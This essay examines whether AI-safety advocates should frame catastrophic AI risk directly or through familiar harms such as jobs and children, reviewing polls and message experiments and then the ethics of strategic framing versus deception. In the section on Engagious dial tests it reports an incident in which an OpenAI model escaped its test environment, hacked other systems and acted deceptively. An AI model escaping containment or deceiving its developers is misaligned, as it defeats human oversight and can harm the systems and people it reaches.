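# Linking AI catastrophe to familiar public concerns: effectiveness, honesty and policy results

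## Why advocates link AI catastrophe to familiar concerns

Some advocates who want to prevent an AI catastrophe focus mostly on other harms in their campaigns, such as children confiding in chatbots, lost jobs, faked videos, data centres' water use and the threat from rival states. Some of them care about these harms for their own sake and see no conflict between addressing them and preventing a catastrophe. Others have concluded that the public will not act on a warning about human extinction, and they want a better way to win support. This approach raises the empirical question of whether it wins support and the ethical question of whether it treats supporters fairly. It may also affect which laws legislators pass.

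A campaigner who wants voters to support a law requiring independent auditors to test powerful AI models before release must choose which reason to give them. Two invented messages illustrate the choice. The first reads, "AI companies are building systems that they may not be able to control, and the result could be human extinction. Tell your senator to require independent testing." The second reads, "A fourteen-year-old told a chatbot that he wanted to die, and the chatbot encouraged him. Tell your senator to require independent testing."

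A *frame* is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, and so the reason it gives for caring. The message about extinction uses a *direct frame*, which gives extinction or loss of control as the main reason. The message about the boy can serve as a *bridging frame*, which starts from a harm people already worry about in order to win support for reducing catastrophic AI risk. *Catastrophic AI risk* is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, whether through human misuse or the system's own conduct. The message about the boy would not be a bridging frame if it came from a parents' group that wanted only safer chatbots, because the group would not be trying to win support for reducing catastrophic risk.

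The best-known direct frame is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, released in May 2023 with the signatures of many prominent researchers. The statement, reproduced in Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for bridging. It argues that engagement has to begin with harms people already recognise, such as threats to jobs, mental health and relationships, and that campaigners should then steer the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophe.

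### Worry and salience

The case for linking AI catastrophe to familiar concerns starts from a gap in polling results. People have tended to report high levels of worry about AI when an interviewer asks how they feel about it, but to rank it low among the problems they want dealt with. An issue's place in that ranking is its *salience*.

Surveys suggest that many people worry about AI but see other problems as more pressing. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 and found them much more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, while 5% expected it to help. In an older British survey, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of adults would name AI as a major risk, about the same share as natural disasters (10%) and far below climate change (58%), nuclear weapons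 (42%) and pandemics (37%). The same organisation found that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI. Its study *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other threats were more pressing, followed by rejection of the idea that AI could cause extinction (23.4%).

Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on earlier political science, argue that salience matters because elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public ranks low. A technology industry with money and lobbyists then has the advantage, even if most voters would prefer stricter rules.

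Much of this argument relies on a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI and employs two of the paper's authors. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment, according to Seismic's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Only 31% felt confident that AI would benefit humanity. Seismic interprets these results to mean that people see AI as something that makes their existing problems worse, rather than as a separate problem, and that campaigners can therefore reach them through those existing problems.

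That reading is plausible, but the percentages do not establish it. The 60% and the 57% are measures of worry. The interviewer supplied the link between AI and relationships, and respondents agreed that it troubled them. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. If about as many people worry about loss of control as about relationships or jobs, campaigners have no reason, based on worry alone, to prefer the familiar harm. The argument for bridging needs evidence that worry about the familiar harm is more likely to lead to action.

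Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons to expect this. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, which makes a forecast of rapidly accelerating AI feel unreal. They also engage less with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer all three from research on other subjects, without direct experiments on AI. They also report that Google search interest in "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, then rose in August 2025 with news coverage of teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing is suggestive, but search volume is a rough proxy, and they warn that it follows the news and may not predict lasting involvement.

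The low ranking may also be going out of date. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a poll by the research firm Public First in which AI ranked above immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry among people's worries. The poll covered rich countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States and emerging economies such as Brazil, India and Nigeria. Its countries and questions differ from Seismic's, so the two results do not establish that concern about AI has risen, but advocates can no longer assume that AI ranks low. Even a high rank would not show which risks respondents had in mind, since someone who ranks AI near the top because she fears for her job may not be worried about extinction.

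### The disputed trend in fear of losing control

Advocates who think direct warnings have failed often point to the trend in public fear of losing control of AI, but accounts of that trend conflict. Trippenbach and colleagues write that this concern is "holding steady" at around 60%. According to an account that appeared online in 2026, Seismic's five-country survey found that it nearly halved in two years, from 67% to 36%. If the second account were right, it would be serious evidence against direct warnings, because warnings of extinction got the most attention in those years.

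Seismic Foundation's own announcement of its findings supports neither account. It reports no trend in fear of losing control, and its only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed a romantic relationship with an AI (Trippenbach and colleagues give 69% for the same item). Seismic did its fieldwork in June 2025, so showing a fall over two years would require an earlier poll, and the people repeating the claim do not name one.

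The claim that concern has held steady is better supported for its level than for its direction. It rests on a UK government survey from 2023 and Seismic's from 2025, and polls by different organisations can agree or differ for reasons unrelated to opinion. A poll from the same summer shows how much the wording and cut-off matter. For *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use". About 31% said extremely, 27% very and 27% somewhat. A writer could truthfully report that 85%, 58% or 31% of Americans are concerned, depending on the cut-off. A change in wording or cut-off could likewise produce a drop from 67% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

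A sound comparison requires asking similar samples the same question at different dates. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* comes closest. It tracks how much American adults worry about AI's impact on their own lives and on society, and it found more worry in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Because the question covers AI in general, the results cannot establish the trend in concern about loss of control, but they make a collapse in that concern less plausible. On present evidence, an advocate can say that a majority express concern about losing control when asked, but not that the share has halved or held steady.

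### What experts and voters fear

Campaigners who start from a familiar harm also have to ask whether AI experts take it seriously. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters to rate 18 risk scenarios by likelihood and by potential damage. The scenarios ranged from privacy violations and economic instability to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation. Voters gave higher ratings than experts on both scales, but the two groups ranked the risks in much the same order. Both considered existential risks much less likely than economic or ethical ones, and much more damaging if they happened.

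The voters rated existential risks as more likely than the experts did, and more of them wanted AI development slowed or paused, which fits poorly with the idea that ordinary people cannot take in talk of catastrophe. Voters who thought misuse of AI likely also tended to think political and economic harms likely, and these judgements correlated with their judgements about catastrophe. Experts treated these more as separate matters. The correlations among voters are encouraging for advocates who want to link catastrophe to familiar concerns, because they could mean that voters see real connections between the harms. But they could also mean that some people are more anxious than others and give high ratings to every harm, in which case worrying about jobs would not lead anyone to worry about extinction.

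The results are from 2024, before the most capable current systems existed. The expert sample should also be treated with caution, because the researchers emailed about 8,000 people who had published papers at the three main machine-learning conferences and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part.

A newer ranking shows how little experts agree on a single top danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which collects a panel's judgements over several rounds. It asked 272 experts which three of 24 AI risks most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% chose them. The centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) followed. The loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves tied at 21.6%. Clearer Thinking's ranking of 16 worries among Americans, based on data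 from October 2025, put misinformation, scams and authoritarian control at the top.

Disinformation and concentrated power worry both the public and experts, so a campaigner can start from either without choosing a harm that experts dismiss. Seismic's case centres on two other worries, relationships and jobs, which are not among the experts' five. Their absence does not make them minor, but an advocate who leads with them is following the public's priorities more than the experts'.

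### Three relations between a familiar harm and catastrophe

How much a campaign on a familiar harm does about catastrophe depends on what connects the two, and there are three possibilities.

Familiar AI harms and an AI catastrophe may have the same cause. Developers who cannot reliably stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager may also be unable to stop a far more capable system from pursuing aims nobody gave it.

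Familiar AI harms and catastrophic risks may have the same remedy, even though their causes differ. For example, auditors who test models before release could catch one model's advice on self-harm and another's instructions for making a pathogen.

In other cases, a familiar concern and AI catastrophe may share only an audience. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use may come to hear a talk on extinction from AI, but a cooling system that uses less water would not change the risk of extinction.

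The claim that two harms share a cause is the most ambitious of these and the easiest to dispute. In the teenager's case, a sceptic can reply that training the chatbot to keep users talking was a commercial decision about one product. If so, the company could correct it without anyone learning how to control a more powerful system. An advocate who claims a common cause should therefore argue that the fault lies in how developers build such systems generally.

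A common remedy requires less agreement, because a parent and a researcher who fears extinction can support the same audit for different reasons. Whether the remedy also addresses catastrophic risk depends on the wording of the law. Trippenbach and colleagues list four measures that a campaign over chatbot suicides might win and that would also bear on catastrophic risk: safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability, and transparency rules with protection for whistleblowers. They also say that such a campaign could stall at something shallow, such as age restrictions. An age limit on companion chatbots may well protect children, but it leaves a company free to build and release a model that could help someone make a weapon.

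An audience is still useful to a movement with few members. Trippenbach and colleagues compare AI with the environment, where separate concerns about clean air, wildlife and energy supply eventually grew into a single political agenda. They present this as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a forecast. That seems right, since people who come together over water bills may not stay for a discussion of losing control of AI. If a familiar concern and AI catastrophe share only an audience, winning the campaign on the first does not advance the advocate's main aim. She must then persuade people about the second, and at that point they learn that it was her main concern.

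This leaves two questions. The first is whether bridging works, meaning that people who hear about a familiar harm become more willing to act and then press for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. Experiments that compare messages can measure willingness to act, but only the resulting laws can show whether the pressure went toward such rules. The second is whether bridging is honest. The advocate in the opening example may believe every word she writes about the boy and still have a different main reason for writing it, so the answer depends on what standard of honesty a campaigner owes the people she recruits.

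## What message tests found

Researchers have tested messages about AI in two main ways. Some studies show people several messages and ask which would move them most. Others randomly assign people to read different messages, then compare what the groups say or do. A preference test is cheap and produces a clear ranking, but only a comparison between groups can show that a message had an effect. The published case for bridging frames relies mainly on a preference test, and the randomised experiments support it less strongly.

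### A ranking of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to learn which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

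The test used *maximum difference scaling*, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. MaxDiff makes respondents choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call every message very convincing, and the researcher learns little.

The survey produced 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 displays, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,543 times. The simplest score for a message is:

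score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

In an example with invented counts, respondents choose a message about jobs as best 1,240 times and as worst 500 times. Its score is (1,240 − 500) ÷ 3,543, or 0.21. A message about extinction that they choose as best 560 times and as worst 1,270 times scores −0.20.

The extinction message's negative score means that it did worse than the average of the 18 messages tested, not necessarily that it put people off. For each question, respondents had to pick a best and a worst message from four, even if they found all four moving, so the 18 scores must average about zero however well the messages work overall. The test had no group that saw no message, so it cannot show how the extinction message affects people compared with seeing none.

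Messages about jobs came first in the actual results, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children scored similarly, which suggests that the theme works regardless of wording. Across the test, the theme mattered more than the rhetorical tactic.

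Because each theme had only three messages, one bad message can pull down the average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a single message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Three messages also cover only a small part of what someone could say about extinction, and Trippenbach and colleagues list the small number of messages as a limitation of their study.

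The theme of weapons of mass destruction beat two of the familiar harms, though an AI system that helps someone build such a weapon is a catastrophic risk. This complicates the usual summary of the test, that messages about catastrophe don't work. Existential risk, tested as its own theme, did worst. An advocate could read the ranking as a reason to talk about pandemics and weapons before talking about extinction, without turning to jobs or children.

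The ranking also varied by group. Respondents aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Women favoured messages about children more than men did, and even people without children ranked that theme second. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The claim in the paper's abstract that it was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" is therefore overstated.

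Focus groups cast doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own employment with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A message about jobs can therefore win a forced choice and still lead people to retrain instead of contacting a senator. People can also want the government to act on jobs without making it a political priority. In a preregistered survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and substantial demand for government action, but they started from the observation that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies.

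### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for avoiding extinction messages, all based on established ideas. One of these is *terror management theory*, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and worldview, often by minimising or rejecting the message. According to this theory, people notice a warning that everyone will die and then dismiss it.

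*Exponential growth bias* affects even highly educated people, including those who know about the bias. This matters here because many extinction scenarios depend on AI systems that speed up their own improvement.

The *self-reference effect* is the tendency to remember information better when it relates to one's own life. Most people know AI takeovers only from films, but parents can easily imagine losing a child. Trippenbach and colleagues add that vivid news stories benefit from the *availability heuristic*, by which people judge how common an event is by how readily examples come to mind. They concede that this may lead people to overestimate how common chatbot-related suicides are.

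Trippenbach and colleagues inferred these effects but did not test them. The ranking counts against terror management theory as a full explanation, because messages about a teenager's suicide and weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet both outscored existential risk. Exponential growth bias has a similar problem, since forecasts of mass unemployment also assume rapid progress in AI. The lack of a personal reference point fits the ranking better.

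It also fits an awkward case that Trippenbach and colleagues raise themselves. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, increased public concern about a threat to human survival. They reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the Second World War. If they are right, extinction messages should become more effective once people have a real event to connect them to.

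### Experiments that compared readers with non-readers

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, set out to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, it described experiments that would present different AI harms to different people and record both their intentions and real steps such as signing a petition. It intended the results for AI safety campaigners and their funders. It also warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

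A supporter of familiar-harm messages summarized the British trial's March 2026 results online. According to the summary, 3,467 adults took part, and environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for jobs, 38 for relationships and 14 for human extinction. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. These figures deserve some caution because they are secondhand and the summary also repeats the unsupported claim that fear of losing control of AI nearly halved.

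The value of 100 for the top harm suggests that the index expresses each harm's result relative to the best one. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act on extinction. An index of this kind also does not show how large the differences are in absolute terms. Suppose that reading about environmental harms raised willingness to act by 0.50 points on a seven-point scale, and reading about extinction raised it by 0.07. The index would show 100 and 14. It would show the same scores if the increases were 0.05 and 0.007, even though neither message would then be much use to a campaigner.

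The summary also reports that more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. A signature is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, but a single figure for all participants shows only that many people will sign after taking part in such a study. Ranking the harms by their effect on signing would require the share of signers among those who read about each harm.

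Taken at face value, the trial supports Trippenbach and colleagues' finding on extinction but weakens their finding on jobs, which fell well behind the environment. Their ranking could not have shown this because the environment was not among their six themes. Which familiar harm ranks highest depends partly on which harms researchers test and on the country, since one test was American and the other British.

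Other experiments suggest that a direct warning does influence people compared with no warning. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a survey experiment on 1,200 Americans that she ran for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). She randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

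The frightening article did the most to raise both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Of those who read it, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk as extremely low. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

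However, readers of all three articles were more willing than the control group to have a federal agency regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not establish that hope works better than fear, though an automatic summary posted beneath Johanna's account presents the result as a finding that hope wins more support for regulation. Participants who thought regulation would be effective were more likely to support it. This may help explain why the hopeful article did at least as well as the others, since a message that describes only the danger gives readers no reason to think regulation would work.

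Every article was about catastrophe, so the experiment did not test whether an article about children or jobs would have had a larger effect. The results do weaken the claim that people cannot engage with extinction at all. Terror management theory suggests that readers of the most frightening article would push the danger away, but on average they rated it higher. Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of an article could have produced its effect.

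An advocate's pilot study supports the same conclusion, but its evidence is weaker. Participants in *Effective AI Outreach* spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They were judging their own change of mind, and some may have said out of politeness that the material affected them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, notes that comparatively little research has examined how people revise their views when they hear structured arguments about extinction.

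### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics also object to direct frames because they fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as biased decisions. If they are right, advocates would have a reason to avoid direct warnings even when the warnings persuade people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about current harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about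 catastrophic risks throughout.

This is the firmest result among the message experiments because the study was large and preregistered. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites the result as support for the broader claim in its title.

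Talk of extinction could draw institutions' time and money, as well as readers' concern, away from other AI harms. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that funds research on extinction cannot spend the same money on research into bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks from treating AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas focused on the future can make documented harms less visible. The experiments cannot test that argument because they showed headlines to individuals.

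Hoes and Gilardi's result bears only indirectly on bridging. They asked whether attention to catastrophe lowers concern about present harms, whereas a bridging campaign needs attention to a present harm to increase support for measures against catastrophe. Their result does suggest that a campaigner who mentions extinction alongside a familiar harm is unlikely to weaken her audience's concern about that harm.

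### A sequence from current to future problems

The opinion research firm Engagious tested a script that does mention both. In a *dial test*, participants show which passages they like by turning a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

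The script that worked across all four groups began with current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy. It moved on to an emerging problem, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Then it turned to future problems, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat. It ended with proposals for government action.

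Engagious had expected current concerns to help make the catastrophic ones credible, but in the July round they did not help enough. The July script supported its warning about catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

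Familiar harms were therefore not enough to make the audience take catastrophe seriously. A real event involving an AI system out of its developers' control had more effect. This would be expected if extinction messages lack reference points. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that people avoid the subject of death, since a vivid example should make them avoid it more. The event's effect also helps explain why tests from 2025 may understate how well direct frames work now. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their survey nine months before the incident.

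However, the dial tests are weak evidence that the order of the material mattered. Engagious does not report testing the same material in a different order, so the script might have done as well if it had opened with Hugging Face. Unlike July's script, the August script also acknowledged that the subject sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have contributed to its results. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research, and focus groups are generally too small to represent the public.

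In the July round, participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, a finding that matters more for policy than the order of the script. The measures in the final script included Energy Department tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of incidents, a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, stronger export controls on AI chips and freedom for states to pass their own safety laws. Conservatives accepted these specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. If this support holds beyond the focus groups, advocates may not need to persuade most voters about extinction to win their approval for rules that would reduce the risk of it, although approval alone would not make the issue a priority for those voters.

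### What the rankings can support

Extinction messages probably raise concern and support for regulation compared with no message, but probably motivate fewer people than messages about familiar harms. The first claim is better supported, because Johanna's experiment and Hoes and Gilardi's both had suitable comparison groups. The second relies on a forced-choice ranking and on an index whose underlying effects are unclear.

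People are also bad at predicting which messages they will respond to. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said they would respond to gentle, polite climate messages, but urgent instructions did better in a test on 350,000 people. MaxDiff relies on the same kind of self-prediction. A campaign deciding how to spend its budget should use the ranking to choose which messages to try, then count the signatures or calls each one produces.

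Most of these studies also come from people with an interest in campaigning. Seismic Foundation staff helped write the paper that favours everyday harms, and another of its authors works at Blue State, a campaign agency. Lightspeed Grants funded Johanna's experiment. None of this shows that anyone distorted a result, and campaigners have good reason to want accurate tests, since a wrong answer wastes their money. But they choose the themes and write the messages, and a team that already doubts extinction messages may unintentionally write weaker ones. Independent researchers could guard against this by having committed advocates of each theme write its messages.

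Even a perfect ranking of messages would not show whether the people moved go on to back the measure the advocate wants, and bridging depends on that step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a message about jobs moves 10 people in every 100 to contact a legislator, and one about extinction moves 3. If nine of the ten ask for retraining grants and one asks for independent testing of powerful models, while all three moved by the extinction message ask for testing, then the extinction message has produced three times as much pressure for testing, the measure the advocate wants. A message's value to her is the number of people it moves multiplied by the share who go on to back that measure, and the message tests estimate only the number moved.

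None of the experiments described here, including Trippenbach and colleagues', tested whether winning support on a familiar harm also increases support for rules that address catastrophe. Engagious came closest, but its participants heard about current harms, an AI system's escape and future catastrophe in a single session, so their support for the six measures cannot be attributed to the familiar harms.

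A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to read a message about children, a message about extinction, both, or neither. They could then ask them to choose between a rule that addresses only the familiar harm, such as age limits on companion chatbots, and one that would also reduce catastrophic risk, such as mandatory testing of the most capable models. Asking for a choice matters because people who have just read about a suicide may well approve of both rules. A second survey some weeks later, with a real petition for each rule, would show whether the message about children had increased support for testing or only for age limits.

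## When strategic framing becomes deception

Suppose the campaigner in the opening example writes about the boy, although extinction worries her more. Nearly all advocacy involves a choice like this, and readers don't expect a leaflet to contain everything its writer thinks. Whether she treats them fairly depends on how accurately she describes the reason she gives and how she handles the one she leaves out.

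### From choosing a reason to telling a lie

If she leads with the boy and mentions extinction further down, she has emphasized one true reason and hidden nothing. If she leaves extinction out, she omits her main reason. She misleads with a true statement if she writes, "My own son is fourteen, and that is why I am writing to you today," hoping that readers will conclude she has no other motive. She exaggerates if she makes the danger to children sound more common or certain than her evidence supports. She lies if she writes that AI worries her only because of its effect on children.

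In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul roughly defines lying as knowingly saying something false with the intent to deceive, and deliberately misleading as saying something true with the intent to lead the audience into a false belief. Saul writes that she would be lying if she said "I'm an expert on statistics", but that she could create the same false impression by truthfully saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

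By these definitions, leaving out a main reason is not in itself lying or misleading, because the campaigner may not intend anyone to believe anything false. She may think a leaflet has room for only one reason. The omission becomes deceptive when she counts on readers to assume that no other reason exists. Two groups could therefore print the same leaflet, one of them deceptively, and an outsider could not tell which from the words alone.

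Saul (2012) argues in *Just go ahead and lie* that misleading is no better than lying, except in certain very special contexts. Many people feel that it is better. As Webber (2023) summarises Saul's argument, the two need not differ in intention or outcome, or even much in the means used. In a standard example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him yesterday, when he was fine, but knows that he has since died. "He's fine" would be a lie, while "I saw him yesterday and he was fine" would be true but misleading. Either answer would give her the same false belief, as the doctor intends.

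Webber thinks people should treat liars more harshly than those who mislead because lying does more damage to the speaker's credibility, as he explains in an interview quoted in Ordinary Philosophy's *On Jonathan Webber’s Discussion on Deception With Words*. This is plausible, since a reader who catches a campaign misleading her can still rely on its literal words, which she couldn't do if she caught it lying. But misleading is still wrong on his view, just less wrong than lying. An advocate who defends a misleading leaflet on the grounds that every sentence in it is true would find no support in Saul's view and very little in Webber's.

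### Tests for a campaigner

In the *disclosure test*, an advocate asks whether supporters would still back the campaign, and not feel deceived, if they learned her main reason for it. A campaign that fails the test may be a *bait-and-switch*, which wins support for one stated purpose and uses it for another that supporters were not told about.

The test needs a qualification, because some parents might withdraw their support on learning that the campaigner belongs to a religion they dislike, yet she had no duty to tell them. Withdrawal counts against her only when the hidden fact affects what she will do with their support. Her fear of extinction usually does, because it influences which clauses of a bill she will fight for.

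An advocate judging her own campaign will also be tempted to assume that her supporters would forgive the framing. She can check by asking some of them. A group with 2,000 petition signers could pick 200 at random, tell them that its main concern is losing control of AI, and ask whether they want to keep their names on the petition.

A more public test comes from Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978), which Fullinwider, in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, considers without peer on its subject. Stein's *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie* adapts the test for counsellors. They should first look for a truthful alternative, and lie only as a last resort. They should then weigh the moral arguments on each side, and finally ask how the public would react if it knew of the lie and the circumstances. For a campaigner, the first step matters most. Unlike a doctor at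 a deathbed, who may have no kind and truthful answer ready, a campaigner can nearly always add a sentence to a leaflet.

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch devised the *onion test* for honesty. Messinger and Critch write in *The Onion Test for Personal and Institutional Honesty* that a person or organisation passes if each layer of information "hides but does not mislead about the information hidden within". People who get closer may learn new things, but the type of thing they learn should not shock them. For example, someone who says that he usually keeps his health information private passes if he turns out to have gout and diabetes, but fails if he turns out to be running a cocaine dealership.

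The onion test therefore permits privacy as long as the outer layer gives fair notice of it. How much notice is fair depends on what the audience already expects, and Messinger and Critch warn that people overestimate how well others can see their intentions. One reviewer of the test doubted that notice is always enough. If a friend says only that he keeps his finances private, some people may think he is poor and others that he is rich, and someone who has been paying for his dinners may be annoyed to learn that he is rich.

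The tests can give different results. A group whose leaflet includes the line "We also work on other risks from advanced AI" has told readers about its wider purpose and probably passes the onion test. The same line might fail the disclosure test, because some supporters might still leave if they learned that the "other risks" include human extinction and matter more to the group than children do.

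### One rule, different reasons

The best defence of bridging frames is that people in a democracy often support the same law for different reasons. Cass Sunstein's *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) calls one form of this an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, but not on the fundamental principle behind it. For example, some people support a statute protecting endangered species because they believe humans have obligations to nature, others because they value stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

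Sunstein thinks this promotes stability and lets people show one another respect, since nobody has to attack a neighbour's deepest commitments to reach a decision. This also applies to the parent and the researcher who back the same audit, and it would be odd to call their alliance dishonest merely because their reasons differ.

But Sunstein's argument justifies leaving disagreements unresolved without justifying hiding them. The conservationists can agree without hiding their reasons. If the researcher has to hide hers, it may be because the parent would not agree if she revealed them.

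The philosopher John Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, goes further and allows people to argue from premises they do not hold. In *reasoning from conjecture*, a speaker starts from what she believes is someone else's basic doctrine and tries to show that it supports a conclusion he has not accepted. She does not assert the doctrine herself and must say so openly. Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, discuss a 2015 speech by the US senator Bernie Sanders at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution. Sanders described himself as a secular Jew, then used New Testament passages to argue that Christians should treat income inequality as a great moral issue.

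An advocate who thinks data centres use too little water to matter could do the same in a farming town by saying, "I don't share your worry about water, but if you have it, you should want the permit rule, and here is why." If she leaves out that she doesn't share the worry, Rawls's defence no longer applies to her. Stevens and Clayton hold that anyone who deliberately conceals her beliefs or intentions is reasoning in bad faith.

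They also warn that an honest speaker may still look insincere, biased or arrogant to people whose beliefs she does not share. They would rather leave the persuading to someone who shares those beliefs. In a campaign on chatbots, the speakers would be parents whose main concern is chatbots. The group would also need to tell these parents its aims, or it would be deceiving them as well as the people they recruit.

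Rawls argues that citizens need not always give their true or "grounding" reasons, because in a diverse society those reasons often come from religious or philosophical doctrines that others cannot be expected to accept. Unlike those doctrines, the prediction that AI could kill everyone is a disputed claim about the world that any citizen can examine, and it appeals to an interest in survival that nearly everyone shares. Respect for other people's deepest beliefs is therefore a weak reason for leaving it out.

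### Sincerity and control

Rawls asks more of speakers than literal truth. In his view, political power is used properly only when those who use it sincerely believe that the reasons they would offer are sufficient. The legal philosopher Micah Schwartzman defends such a sincerity requirement. His work starts from the idea that a legitimate state needs citizens and officials to justify their decisions publicly, according to the profile *Micah J. Schwartzman*. The abstract of his article on reasoning from conjecture says that he also defends that practice against the charge of insincerity, so the requirement does not rule out openly arguing from someone else's premises.

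If the campaigner would support independent audits for the sake of children alone, she considers that reason sufficient and can sincerely offer the boy as a reason for them, even though he is not her main reason. If she thinks audits would be a clumsy and expensive way to protect children, and that only the risk of catastrophe justifies the cost, then she is offering parents an argument she considers inadequate, even if every sentence in her leaflet is true.

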